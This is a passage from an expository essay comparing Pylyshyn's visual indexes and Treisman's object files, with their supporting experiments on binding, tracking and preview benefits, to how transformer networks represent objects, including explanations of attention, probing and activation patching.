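# Object files and visual indexes compared with entity representations in neural networks

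## The problem of keeping each object's features together

Cognitive scientists have proposed visual indexes and object files to explain how people keep several objects distinct at once. A visual index is a pointer that picks out a visible thing without describing it. An object file is a temporary record of one object, which a person updates as the object moves or changes. Researchers have recently found structures in transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, that seem to play a related role, and some describe these structures in similar terms.

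Both lines of research start from the binding problem, the question of how a brain or a network represents which features belong to the same object. Representing this is called feature binding. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, illustrate the problem with an image of a red square and a blue circle. A system that records only which features are present would list red, blue, square and circle, and it would produce the same list for an image of a blue square and a red circle.

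The ambiguity grows quickly. If *n* objects all differ in colour and in shape, then *n*! pairings fit the same list of colours and shapes, which is 2 for two objects and 24 for four. If the objects also differ in size, the number is (*n*!)², or 576 for four objects. A separate detector for every combination, such as "red square", could avoid the ambiguity, but ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 detectors, and adding ten sizes and ten directions of motion would bring the total to 10,000.

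The problem also arises outside vision, its best-studied case. A reader of "Ann has the pear and Bob has the plum" must keep track of who has what. *The Binding Problem 2.0* (Yu and Lau, 2023) extends the question beyond perceptual features.

### Types and individuals

Even a full set of combination detectors could not tell two identical red squares apart, because any description of one square's colour, shape or size also fits the other. "Red square" describes a type, which any number of things can belong to, and each of the two squares is an individual member of that type. (Philosophers usually call the individual a "token", but in work on language models a token is a piece of text.)

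Two identical red squares can be told apart by location at any one moment, since one is on the left and the other is on the right. If they slowly trade places, the description of the scene is the same at the end as at the start, but someone who watched knows that the square now on the left began on the right. A list of features and locations, however long, leaves out this knowledge of an individual and its history.

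### Feature integration theory

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) gives the most influential account of binding in human vision. It distinguishes a dimension, such as colour, from a feature, which is a value on that dimension, such as red. According to the theory, the visual system registers features early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once, processing each dimension separately. Identifying objects happens later and requires focused attention, which Treisman and Gelade compare to glue.

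In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Treisman describes separate maps for colours, orientations and other features, all connected to a master map of locations. When attention selects a location, it retrieves the features that the maps hold for that place and combines them into a temporary representation of one object. The system then compares this representation with stored knowledge to identify the object. Without attention, a person may know that red is present somewhere but not which object it belongs to.

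Treisman and Gelade first tested the theory with visual search. Six people looked for a target on cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. In one condition, the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so neither its colour nor its shape was enough to find it. In the other, people looked for any blue letter or any S among the same brown Ts and green Xs. Search times for the green T rose in a straight line with the number of letters, at a rate that implies about 60 milliseconds per letter checked. For the blue letter or the S, each extra letter added about 3 milliseconds. Search times for the green T rose about half as steeply when the target was present as when it was absent (a ratio of 0.43), which is roughly what one would expect if people check letters one at a time and stop when they find the target, on average halfway through.

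Search speed is a less reliable measure of binding than this suggests. Later experiments, including Treisman's own, found much faster searches when the features were very easy to tell apart. People found combinations of colour and size quickly, but were slow to find combinations of motion and orientation. Treisman's explanation is that people can set aside a whole group, such as everything moving left and right, and then look for the one green item that remains. They would then find the target without binding its features, so a fast search is weak evidence for or against binding.

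Treisman and Gelade tested the role of location more directly in a further experiment. They briefly showed people a grid of red Os and blue Xs that contained either an orange letter or an H, and asked which it was and where. When people misplaced the target by more than one square, they still identified it correctly about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the target was instead a red X or a blue O, which differed from the other letters only in its combination of color and shape, people who got the location wrong identified it no better than chance. People can apparently detect a single feature, but not a combination of features, without knowing where it is.

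### Illusory conjunctions

If attention binds an object's features together, then people who cannot attend to each object should sometimes report a feature as belonging to the wrong one. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, call such errors illusory conjunctions. In their example, someone looks at a red rose with green leaves in a grey vase and sees a green rose, a red vase and grey leaves.

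To produce these errors, the experimenters briefly flashed a row of coloured letters with a digit at each end. Participants had to report the digits first, which kept them from focusing on the letters one by one. They then reported any letters they had seen, with their colours. According to Treisman, they paired a colour with the wrong letter on about a third of trials. Correct pairings were only slightly more common.

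The raw rate of illusory conjunctions is too high, because someone who missed a letter's colour might name another letter's colour by chance. Experimenters estimate how often this happens from feature errors, which are reports of a feature that appeared nowhere in the display. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, give the arithmetic for a task with one target letter, one distractor letter and four possible colours. A guess names the target's colour a quarter of the time, the distractor's colour a quarter of the time, and an absent colour half the time. So if people name absent colours on 10% of trials, they name the distractor's colour by guessing on 5%, and only the excess over 5% counts as illusory conjunctions.

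Treisman and Schmidt found more conjunction errors than feature errors only when people had to report the digits. But the two conditions also differed in other ways. A later study, *Illusory conjunctions*, lists the length of the display, how soon people could give their report, and uncertainty about where the target would appear. *Demystifying visual awareness* adds that the experimenters adjusted the display time to set the difficulty, and that such errors would be expected in any task that is difficult but possible.

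Several of Henderson and McClelland's early experiments followed the conditions that the theory lays down and produced no illusory conjunctions. They argue that most published cases involve closely spaced items and come from crowding, a limit of vision in which neighbouring items interfere with each other. In one study, errors of this kind appeared even when people had 15 seconds to look and no second task. Henderson and McClelland eventually produced illusory conjunctions between distant items reliably. These were common when the target letter lay just inside one of the digits, on the side nearer the centre of gaze, and the position of the letter that supplied the wrong colour hardly mattered. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that features mix freely within a spotlight of attention, since both letters would then have to be inside it.

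People may also see the letters correctly and then muddle them in memory, since they always report them after seeing them, as Cathleen Moore notes in the Psychonomic Society's *AP&P Digital Event*. When Henderson and McClelland had people report the letter before the digits on every trial, the effect disappeared. But people who know they will report the letter first may also give the digits less priority, so this result is not conclusive. In a later experiment, people learned which to report first only after they had seen the display. The effect was weaker when they reported the letter first, but it remained, so memory is probably not the whole explanation.

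A patient known as R.M. had two strokes that damaged both sides of the brain towards the back, in regions that help to direct attention. Reynolds and Desimone (1999), in *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem*, report that he often mismatched the colours and identities of two letters, even after looking at them for up to ten seconds. According to *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, he might report a yellow triangle when shown a yellow square and a blue triangle. He also could not say where objects were, though he perceived their features relatively well. This fits the theory's claim that features are bound through their locations, but the damage was so extensive that it is hard to isolate one cause.

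Reynolds and Desimone also suggest why a brain would have this problem. Visual neurons respond to stimuli within a limited region, called the receptive field, which is larger at later stages of processing. When two objects fall inside the same field, a neuron tuned to red and a neuron tuned to vertical can both be active whether or not either object is both red and vertical. Recordings from monkeys show that attention helps. When a monkey attends to one of two stimuli in a neuron's field, the neuron responds almost as if the other were absent.

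Some neuroscientists deny that there is a problem to solve. H. S. Scholte and E. H. F. de Haan, in *Beyond binding from modular to natural vision* (2025), trace the supposed problem to a mistaken picture of the visual cortex as a set of separate modules for colour, motion and so on. Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, replies with cases where binding goes systematically wrong. In one display, red dots in the centre drift one way and green dots the other, while at the edges the directions are swapped. People who look near the centre can see all the red dots drift the same way, so they see the dots at the edges moving in the wrong direction. Arnold seems right that such errors need explaining. Whatever the layout of the cortex, any system that can tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle must somehow represent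 which colour goes with which shape.

### Four functions and a limit

Binding is one of four functions a system must perform to handle several objects. It helps to distinguish these functions because a mechanism may perform one but not another.

To represent a scene with two red squares and a blue circle, a system has to individuate the objects, treating the two squares as separate things. It has to track them over time, so that it can still tell the squares apart after they trade places. It has to group each object's features, putting red with the square and blue with the circle. It also has to retrieve those features on demand, for example by answering "blue" when asked for the circle's colour.

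Tracking objects, grouping each object's features, and retrieving those features can occur separately. Someone who glimpses two birds take off may know that there were two, and follow both, without noticing the colour of either. A photograph's caption can group each object's features correctly without tracking any object. A system might also store every pairing of object and feature correctly but fail to answer a question about one of them because it cannot find the right record.

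In many tasks, people can handle only about four objects before their performance falls. This capacity limit is not enough to identify the mechanism behind it. Two systems can perform the same function with different limits, just as a notebook can have room for four entries or four hundred, and they can also share a limit for unrelated reasons.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors. For text, each vector starts as a token, which is a word or part of a word. For an image, each vector starts as a patch, which is one small square in a grid that divides the picture. One object often covers several patches, so a network has to group the object's patches as well as its features.

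At every token or patch the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what the layer computes, including information it takes from other positions. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, a single vector can carry several pieces of information in different directions, such as "red" and "second object in the sentence".

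Information moves from one position to another through attention, which shares little more than a name with the attention that psychologists study. A layer contains several attention heads. Each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the head compares the query there with the key at each position $j$ and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1. It then adds up the values in those proportions:

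$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In most language models a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens.

Suppose a model is given an image of a red square and has to complete "the color of the square is". An attention head at the last word could have a query that matches the keys of the patches covering the square, and the values at those patches could carry red. Since the head uses keys to find the patches and then reads their values, the information a network uses to find an object can be quite different from the feature it retrieves.

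### Probes and patching

Researchers have two main methods for finding out what these vectors do, and much of the disagreement about objects in networks depends on how the two differ.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations, such as whether the square is red. If it succeeds on new examples, the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract. The network itself may never use that information, because a vector can retain details of the input that no later layer draws on.

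Probes for single features also cannot show that a network has linked those features into objects. A probe for "red" and a probe for "square" will both succeed on a red square with a blue circle, and just as well on a red circle with a blue square. *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, makes this criticism of much existing work.

Patching tests whether a network uses particular activations to produce its output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the first image has a red square and a blue circle, the second has the colours swapped, and the network is asked for the colour of the square in both. If copying one vector from the second run into the first changes the answer from red to blue, that vector affects the answer.

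Assouel and colleagues measure such effects with a score:

$$s = (M(c^*)[a^*] - M(c^*)[a]) - (M(c)[a^*] - M(c)[a])$$

$M(c)[a]$ is the network's raw score for the original answer $a$ in the untouched run, $c^*$ marks the patched run, and $a^*$ is the answer the patch should produce. If red scores 4 points above blue before the patch and 4 points below blue after it, $s$ is 8. If the patch has no effect, $s$ is 0.

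A large score shows that the network uses some information in the copied activations for this task. To identify that information, the researcher has to choose two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as the positions of the objects. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the network may also hold the same information somewhere the patch didn't change.

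## Visual indexes: picking out objects without describing them

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn came to the idea of visual indexes in the late 1970s, when he and his colleagues were trying to model how people reason with diagrams. People notice a diagram's properties one at a time. In an example from *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (Pylyshyn, 2001), a person who notices that an angle is a right angle has to add this fact to what they already know about that corner rather than another. Their eyes also keep moving, so the corner may leave the small central area of sharp vision and later return. Textbooks avoid this difficulty by labeling each corner with a letter, but most things in the world have no labels.

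### Why descriptions are not enough

A person could try to find the right corner by its description. Suppose they have already stored that exactly one object has property *P*, and they now notice that an object has property *Q*. They would check whether this object also has *P*, look up the record of the thing with *P*, and add *Q* to it. Pylyshyn, in *The Empirical Case for Bare Demonstratives in Vision*, writes the result as

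$$P(x) \land Q(y) \land x = y$$

To add each new fact, the person would have to recall the description they last used to store the object. This method fails if the object has since lost *P*, or if something else has gained it. If the person could refer to the object directly, as *a*, they could simply store *Q(a)*.

Relations between objects raise the same difficulty. To see that four dots out of twenty lie on a straight line, the visual system has to specify which four, while ignoring their sizes and colours.

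Pylyshyn compares an index to the words "this" and "that", which philosophers call demonstratives. A person can think "that is red" about something they have not yet recognised, and can pick out one speck among countless identical ones on a beach. Pylyshyn thinks vision needs a bare "this", although some philosophers hold that a demonstrative always carries a description, as in "this brown dog". An index also refers to one individual, as a proper name does, but it lasts only while the object is in view.

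Pylyshyn calls this kind of reference preconceptual. People usually represent a thing as a certain kind of thing. A lost traveller might take a bright spot in the sky to be the North Star, for example, and may be wrong. An index connects the mind to the spot through a purely causal process, without classifying it, so in his view it cannot misrepresent the spot. He also argues that thought needs some connection of this kind. If people could pick things out only by concepts, and explain those concepts only by further concepts, their thoughts would never refer to particular things in the world.

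### How an index works

Pylyshyn also calls indexes FINSTs, short for "fingers of instantiation". Scholl and Pylyshyn (1999), in *Tracking Multiple Items Through Occlusion*, repeat the analogy behind the name. Someone who rests a finger on each of two objects can tell that one is to the left of the other, and follow both as they move, without knowing what either is.

According to the theory, early visual processing first groups features into clusters, most of which correspond to separate physical objects. Recently activated clusters, such as those produced when something has just appeared, compete for a pool of four or five indexes. The stimulus mostly determines which clusters get one, though a person can influence this indirectly by moving their attention until it meets something that captures an index. An index stays with its cluster as the cluster moves or changes, within limits that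 Pylyshyn left as an empirical question. Only indexed objects can be processed further, for example when a person checks whether one is red, compares two of them, or looks at or reaches for one.

An index is therefore like a pointer in a computer program, which gives access to stored data but contains none of it. It is content-independent, meaning that it stays the same whatever features its object has. It performs three of the four functions, since it individuates objects, follows them and gives access to their features, but does not collect those features. The psychologists who proposed object files suggested that an index might be the first stage of an object file, before any features are attached.

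Indexing can be preconceptual and still depend on an object's properties. Pylyshyn points out that a cluster captures an index because it has some properties and not others, just as a cell tuned to red responds to red light without having a concept of red. He cites a simple network that could pick out objects this way. It contains a map of the visual field on which the most active location suppresses the others, and a signal then goes to that location to test for a particular feature. Activity also spreads to neighbouring locations, so when the object moves a little, the peak moves with it. The network never stores a description of the object or even its coordinates.

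Burkell and Pylyshyn tested whether people can access indexed objects directly. They showed 11 black Xs for a second and then added three to five more. A tenth of a second later, every X lost one stroke and the other turned red or green, leaving coloured lines tilted left or right. People had to find, say, a green line tilted to the left, and it was always among the late items. The full display contained every combination of colour and tilt, which normally makes search slow, but search times depended only on the late items. If the target differed from all the other late items in a single feature, people searched as they do in an easy display. Placing the late items further apart did not slow the search either, as it should have if attention had to scan the space between them.

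Watson and Humphreys found much the same in independent experiments but attributed it to suppression of the older items. Pylyshyn replies that a brain could implement indexes through suppression, activation or both. If so, the experiments support direct access to several selected objects but provide little evidence about the mechanism behind it.

### Tracking identical objects

The best-known evidence for indexes comes from a task now called multiple object tracking, which Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) devised in *Tracking multiple independent targets*. Seven students looked at ten identical white crosses, one to five of which flashed to mark them as targets. After the flashing stopped, all ten crosses moved unpredictably for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. At some point a solid square briefly replaced one of the crosses, and the students had to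 press a key only if that cross was a target. Only their histories distinguished the targets from the other crosses, as with two identical squares that trade places.

The students responded correctly to 97.9% of flashes on a target when following one cross and 85.6% when following five. They also responded more slowly when following more targets.

A single spotlight of attention might track the targets by moving quickly from one to the next. It would store each target's location, return there on the next round, take the nearest object to be the target, and update the stored location. This fails whenever a distractor (one of the other objects) is now closer to the stored location than the target is.

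Pylyshyn and Storm designed a second experiment to make such mistakes frequent. Eleven people followed four targets among four distractors. The objects moved at an average of about 7.6 degrees of visual angle per second, and another object was always within 1.5 degrees of each target. The shortest path linking the four targets averaged 34 degrees. At 4 milliseconds per degree, the fastest speed reported for attention at the time, visiting each target once would take about 136 milliseconds. Each target would move about one degree in that time, often far enough to be confused with a neighbour.

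Pylyshyn and Storm calculated from the objects' actual paths that a spotlight moving at this speed would succeed on fewer than 20% of trials, even if it predicted where each target was heading. The calculation assumed that a lost target stayed lost. When they simulated a slower, more typical speed but allowed the spotlight to find lost targets again by luck, it succeeded on 39.8% of trials. The experiment had three possible responses, so guessing on the remaining trials would raise that to about 60%. People were right on 87.1% of the trials in which a target flashed.

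People might also have followed only some of the targets and guessed about the others. If they followed *t* of the four, Pylyshyn and Storm estimated that their accuracy would be

$$E(t) = 0.979^{\,t}\cdot\frac{t}{4} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{4-t}{4}$$

The first term covers flashes on a target the person is following, and its value of 0.979 comes from the accuracy with one target in the earlier experiment. The second term covers guesses about the rest. The formula gives 49% if the person follows one target, 65% for two, 79% for three and 92% for four. The observed 87% was significantly higher than the first three figures and not significantly different from the last.

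These results are strong evidence against a single moving spotlight, but other kinds of parallel tracking could also produce them. Pylyshyn concedes that four separate beams of attention might each follow a target. He is more confident that people do not widen one beam to cover all the targets. In later experiments, people detected changes to objects inside the area enclosed by the targets no better than changes to objects outside it. The psychologist Steven Yantis proposed that people imagine the targets as the corners of a single shape and follow it as it deforms. Imagining a shape seems to help, but as Pylyshyn replies, the corners move independently, so a person has to follow each of them to know the shape.

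The theory also does not straightforwardly explain why people did worse with more targets. Pylyshyn and Storm suggest that people follow all the targets in parallel but check them one at a time after a flash. This would slow responses, but it is less clear why it would cause more errors while some indexes were still unused. They left open the alternative that all the targets share a limited resource.

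### Behind an occluder

Objects often pass behind one another, which breaks the continuous path that an index is supposed to follow. Scholl and Pylyshyn had people track four targets among eight items under four conditions. In one, the items stayed visible as they crossed outlined rectangles. In another, the rectangles acted as solid screens, and each item slid out of view at one edge and emerged at another. The other two conditions had no visible rectangles. When items reached the same places, they vanished and reappeared all at once in one condition, and shrank to a point and later grew back in the other.

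People tracked items that passed behind screens as well as they tracked items that stayed in view, even when the screens were invisible. They did worse when the items shrank or vanished suddenly. The length of the gap cannot explain why they did worse with shrinking items, because those items disappeared at the same times and at the same rate as the ones that went behind a screen. Tracking seems to depend on whether an item disappears the way an object does when something covers it, gradually and along a fixed edge.

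Franconeri, Pylyshyn and Scholl (2012), in *A simple proximity heuristic allows tracking of multiple objects through occlusion*, examined how people connect an object that disappears with the one that reappears. They found that people always tracked better when objects reappeared closer to where they had disappeared. They conclude that the visual system links the two views using only the distance between them.

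Tracking objects while they are hidden is awkward for the claim that indexes encode no properties, not even location. When an object is visible, its index could simply follow the activity the object causes. That activity stops once the object is hidden, so the visual system must keep some trace of where the object was. Scholl and Pylyshyn acknowledge that a simple network would lose a hidden object unless some further process compensated. That process may be separate from the index, but it seems to store a location.

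### Knowing where the targets are but not which is which

Pylyshyn's *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004) reports that people who tracked four targets could pick them out well at the end but were poor at saying which one had been which. Each target had an identity at the start, such as a name or a starting position in one of the four corners of the screen. If an index works like a finger that stays on one object, people should also have known which target was which.

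Part of the explanation may be that the indexes on two targets sometimes swap. The person then mixes up the targets' names but still picks both at the end, so the swap does not count as a tracking error. If an index moves from a target to a distractor, it does count, because the person picks the wrong object. To account for the results, swaps between two targets would have to be much more common than swaps between a target and a distractor, and it is not obvious why they would be when all the objects look alike. A person might also keep an index on each object but forget which name went with which index. In that case, the index would be giving poor access to what the person knew about the object.

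Pylyshyn also describes experiments in which people tracking objects did not notice, and could not report, that a target had changed colour or shape while it was behind a screen or during a brief blank. He takes this as evidence that tracking ignores such properties. This evidence is weakened by the fact that noticing a change requires comparing the old feature with the new one, and someone might store both without comparing them.

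### Attention, position and features

Pylyshyn used to describe indexing as "preattentive", but he later dropped the word. Following several objects takes effort and usually interferes with other tasks, and many psychologists take either as a sign of attention. Pylyshyn still holds that the index itself works automatically. He attributes the effort to other parts of the task, such as ignoring new objects that would capture an index, refreshing indexes that fade, and recovering ones that have been lost. This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test, since almost any sign of effort could come from these activities.

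Position clearly matters for tracking. Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009) describe a widely held view that it matters more than anything else in treating an object as the same one over time. In this view, a marker follows the object's position as it moves, and colour and shape then attach to the marker. An index also depends on position in this sense, because it follows a cluster from place to place. Pylyshyn claims only that the visual system does not find the object by looking up a record of its position.

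However, people can also use features to keep an object distinct when its position does not distinguish it. Blaser, Pylyshyn and Holcombe had people follow one of two patterns that occupied the same place. The patterns gradually changed in colour, orientation and stripe spacing, and people could tell them apart only by the continuity of these changes. They could follow one such pattern but not several, so tracking by features may require full attention.

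Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about how much an object's features help to pick it out. In *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, Quilty-Dunn and Green consider three views: that all the properties a person perceives in an object help, that none do (Pylyshyn's view), and that one privileged set does. They argue that experiments count against all three, and defend a flexible model in which the properties that guide reference can vary.

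Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026), in *Probing the language of perception*, compare perception to the sentence "that red bar is tilted", in which "red" helps to identify the bar and "tilted" adds a fact about it. They propose that features that make an object pop out from its surroundings work like "red", and that the object file stores the others as further information. If this is right, the visual equivalent of "this" is often closer to "this red one", at least when the object is first picked out. People may still not need the colour to keep tracking the object afterwards, and this is the point on which the tracking experiments best support Pylyshyn.

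### What the system picks out

Pylyshyn defines a visual object as whatever early vision can pick out and follow, which leaves open what those things are. According to a popular view, the system is tuned to solid bodies, which are three-dimensional, hold together and have a boundary. Some of the support for this view comes from infants. Eight-month-olds who watch objects go behind a screen look longer if the wrong number is there when the screen is removed. They fail to keep track in this way of things they have seen someone pour from a beaker or take apart and reassemble.

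Green (2018), in *What Do Object Files Pick Out?*, argues that this evidence fits a more permissive view equally well. People see certain parts of an image as one unit according to rules of perceptual organisation, for example because the parts are connected or move together. Green proposes that the system selects and follows whatever these rules group into a unit, which usually includes solid bodies but also includes other things.

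People are bad at tracking one end of each of several moving lines, though they do somewhat better when the ends are distinct, as on a dumbbell. Both views can explain this, since the end of a line is neither a separate body nor a separate perceptual unit. Holes are a better test because a hole has no material of its own to hold together. Horowitz and Kuzmova found that people can track holes about as well as objects, which favours Green's view.

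In an experiment by vanMarle and Scholl, people had trouble tracking shapes that moved like a poured liquid, stretching out at the front and then drawing in at the back. The difficulty may come from locating the shapes rather than from any requirement that they behave like solid bodies, since people are also worse at judging the location of a single object that is growing or shrinking.

### Whether indexes represent anything

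For Pylyshyn, picking out and following objects belongs to what he calls the functional architecture of the mind, the basic operations that thinking uses but does not carry out. The connection between an index and its object has no content that could be true or false. A person can be mistaken only when they judge something about the object, as in "that is blue".

In *Visual Reference and Iconic Content*, Echeverri (2017) argues that object files have content from the start, because they work like pictures. Parts of a picture of a dog represent parts of the dog, such as its ears, whereas no part of the word "dog" represents an ear. A picture can also be accurate or inaccurate without making a statement. Echeverri's theory does include simple pointers that refer causally, but to edges, junctions and patches of colour instead of whole objects. The visual system combines these pointers into an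 object file according to built-in principles, for example that objects hold together and follow continuous paths. The file is accurate if the elements they point to are combined in the same way in the world.

Echeverri's main example uses two lemons of the same size, colour and texture, each cut in half. Someone places half of one lemon against half of the other, and an observer sees a single object. According to Echeverri, the observer's object file is already wrong before it attributes any property to the object, because it joins parts of two different things.

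Echeverri agrees with Pylyshyn that reference by description must eventually end in a causal connection, but on this account the connection can be to edges and colours. The account is also compatible with people failing to notice changes of colour. Someone watching joggers across a distant field needs each jogger to contrast with the grass, but does not need to remember what colour anyone is wearing.

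Echeverri thinks tracking errors favour the pictorial view. People do worse when there are more distractors, and Echeverri explains this as a kind of misrepresentation, in which the visual system joins the paths of a target and a distractor as though they belonged to one object. Echeverri thinks Pylyshyn would have to add a special explanation for such errors. That seems too harsh, because activity in the network Pylyshyn describes spreads to nearby locations, so one would expect an index to slip from a target to a distractor that came close. Both accounts can therefore predict the errors, but they differ over whether an index that has slipped misrepresents the world or merely points to something else.

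A more serious objection is that a causal connection alone does not explain why people form object files for some things and not others, since they have causal connections to many kinds of things, including explosions, flashes of light and piles of sand. As Echeverri notes, Pylyshyn accepted that the properties that attract indexes may have nothing in common except that they attract them. The grouping rules that Green describes could help explain why only some things get object files, but they would do so for either account, because Pylyshyn already assumes that early vision groups features before it assigns an index.

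The disagreement about the lemons is about what an object file refers to. Pylyshyn says a visual object is whatever early vision treats as one thing. On that view, the two halves are one visual object, and the observer's only mistake is to then take it for a lemon. Echeverri requires object files to refer to things that exist independently of how anyone sees them, so on that view the file itself is wrong. Tracking experiments are unlikely to settle this, since both sides expect the same behaviour. Echeverri doubts that any argument could prove that visual reference has content, and defends the pictorial account as the better explanation overall.

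## Object files: collecting and updating what is known of an object

A visual index gives access to an object but stores nothing about it. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed object files to explain how people collect an object's features and keep them up to date. The visual system opens a file when an object appears, addresses the file by the object's location at that moment, and revises it as new information arrives. According to Treisman, a file might contain a time and a place, the object's properties and the relations between them, and its identity and name once the person has recognised it.

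The file for one bird on a fence might record that it is brown and has just turned its head. An identical bird beside it would get a separate file with almost the same contents.

### Three operations

In this theory, three operations keep a file up to date. Correspondence determines whether an object in view is new or one the person saw a moment ago in another place. Reviewing retrieves the earlier object's file, which may include features no longer visible. Impletion combines the retrieved information with the current view, so that the person sees one object moving or changing.

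Impletion is easiest to notice when two nearby lights flash in turn. Neither light moves, but with the right timing people see a single light jump back and forth. The visual system treats the second flash as a later state of the first object and fills in a movement between them.

Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs used the example of onlookers who mistake Superman for a bird and then for a plane. Suppose someone notices a dark speck above a rooftop. Their visual system opens a file for that location and records "small" and "dark", then adds "bird" after a comparison with stored knowledge. A second later, a larger shape with stiff wings appears slightly to the left. The speck could have moved there in that time, so correspondence treats the two as the same object. Reviewing retrieves the file, and impletion combines the old size with the new one, so the person sees one thing coming closer. The file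 now contains "large" and "plane". When the person makes out a cape, "Superman" replaces "plane".

By then almost everything in the file has changed, but it still belongs to the same object. If the visual system had used the labels to choose a file, it would have opened three files, and the person would have seen three different things. If the winged shape had appeared on the far side of the sky, correspondence would have failed, and the visual system would have opened a second file.

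Johns Hopkins University's *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, It's – a Key Discovery about Human Memory* uses the same story to introduce a finding about long-term memory. Psychologists there found that whether people can visually track an object affects how well they remember it later. Keeping one file open may therefore help people form a lasting memory, although the file itself is temporary.

Expectations seem to have little influence on which features enter a file. Treisman describes an experiment in which people expected to see a carrot and were shown a blue one. They were no more likely to see it as orange when another object in the display was orange than when nothing was. Treisman concludes that knowledge of carrots matters only after attention has selected the features.

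### The preview experiment

To test the theory, Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs showed people two squares and flashed a letter in each. The empty squares then moved to new positions, and a single letter appeared in one of them. People had to name this letter as quickly as possible. They named it about 30 milliseconds faster if it had appeared in the same square before than if it had appeared in the other square.

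Psychologists call this difference the object-specific preview benefit:

$$B = T_{\text{other}} - T_{\text{same}}$$

$T_{\text{same}}$ is the average time to name a letter that returns in its own square, and $T_{\text{other}}$ is the average time when it returns in the other square. If these are 500 and 530 milliseconds, the benefit is 30 milliseconds. People have already seen the letter in both cases, so subtracting the times cancels any general advantage of having seen it. Treisman reports no such advantage here, since a preview in the other square did not make naming faster.

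To produce this benefit, the visual system must have stored each letter with its square and kept them together as the square moved. The letter's original location cannot explain the benefit, because the squares ended up in positions that neither letter had occupied. The experimenters also kept the time and distance between the letter's two appearances the same in both conditions.

People could have ignored the first two letters, since they only had to name the last one. Kahneman and colleagues took the benefit as a sign that a new stimulus automatically triggers retrieval of a file. According to *Visual working memory's pointer system* (Balaban and Luria, 2025), most later studies use a different task, in which people say whether the final letter appeared anywhere in the preview. This gives them a reason to remember the earlier letters, so a benefit in this task is weaker evidence that retrieval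 is automatic.

The moving squares also helped with a question that stationary displays had left open. In a 1985 experiment by Nissen, people reported an object's shape and location when given its colour as a cue. Their accuracy fitted a simple product:

$$P(\text{location and shape} \mid \text{colour}) = P(\text{location} \mid \text{colour}) \times P(\text{shape} \mid \text{location})$$

Nissen concluded that people use one feature to find a location and then use the location to find the other feature. On this account, if people found the location from the colour 80% of the time, and the shape from the location 90% of the time, they would get both right 72% of the time. But as Pylyshyn points out, nothing in the display moved, so people could equally have used the colour to find an object and then read off that object's shape. In the preview experiment, the benefit of previewing the letter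 moved with the square, which favours the view that people find features through objects.

Henderson and Anes found that the benefit also persists across eye movements. In everyday vision, the image of a stationary object shifts across the retina whenever the eyes move, so a record tied to one position on the retina would stop matching its object each time.

A letter is a familiar symbol, so a file might need to store only a link to what the person already knows about that letter. Mitroff, Scholl and Noles tested this with unfamiliar faces in *Object files can be purely episodic* (2007). People recognised a face faster when it returned on the same moving object, so a file can also store the particular appearance of something the person has seen only once.

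### Continuity and sudden changes

According to Treisman, the visual system adds new information to the object most continuous with it in space and time. If a frog turned into a prince, people would see one character transformed, even though its shape, colour and identity had changed.

Experiments on the preview benefit mostly support the priority of space and time over surface features. Mitroff and Alvarez found the benefit when a continuous path linked two views of an object, but not when the views shared only surface features such as colour. However, *Features, as well as space and time, guide object persistence* (2010) reports that a sudden change in an object's features can disrupt the benefit even when the object's path is continuous. The two findings are compatible because matching features may be too weak to join two separate things, while a sudden mismatch can be enough to break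 an existing link.

The frog is therefore a weaker example than Superman, whose appearance changes gradually as he approaches. Someone watching the frog might still see a single character, since the preview benefit measures access to a file's old contents, not what the person consciously sees.

### How files and indexes differ

Pylyshyn agrees with the proponents of object files that an index could be the first stage of a file. In his account, a person who notices a new feature of an object stores it under that object's index.

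The two theories differ over what the visual system needs in order to follow an object. An object file includes a place and a time, which the correspondence process can compare with the new view. In Pylyshyn's theory, tracking does not use the file's contents, so a person could still follow an object if its file were empty or recorded the wrong colour.

Eye movements are useful for comparing these ideas, because after each one the visual system has to match the objects in the new view with those in the old. According to the saccade-target theory, it does this by storing distinctive features of the object the eyes are about to land on, then searching for those features after the movement. It then finds other objects from their remembered positions relative to that one. Irwin found that people can retain the locations of about four objects across an eye movement, which would be enough for this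 method to work for a few objects.

Pylyshyn suggests that indexes could survive the eye movement and make the search unnecessary. His evidence is an informal observation that people track multiple objects equally well whether or not they are allowed to move their eyes. This fits his theory but does not rule out the alternative. The objects look alike, so searching for distinctive features would not help, but remembered positions still might.

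People do not have to store much about an object if they can look at it again whenever they need more information. In an experiment by Ballard and colleagues, people copied a pattern of coloured blocks. Each time they looked at the pattern, they seemed to take in only the colour or the location of one block, and they preferred to look again for what they needed next. Object files may therefore often contain less than people's impression of a detailed scene suggests.

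### Pictures or sentences

An object file could record a red square the way a picture does, as Echeverri proposes, or the way a sentence does. A single point in a colour photograph has both a colour and a location. A sentence uses separate words for separate features, so someone could cross out "red" and leave "square". Philosophers call picture-like representations iconic and sentence-like ones discursive or propositional.

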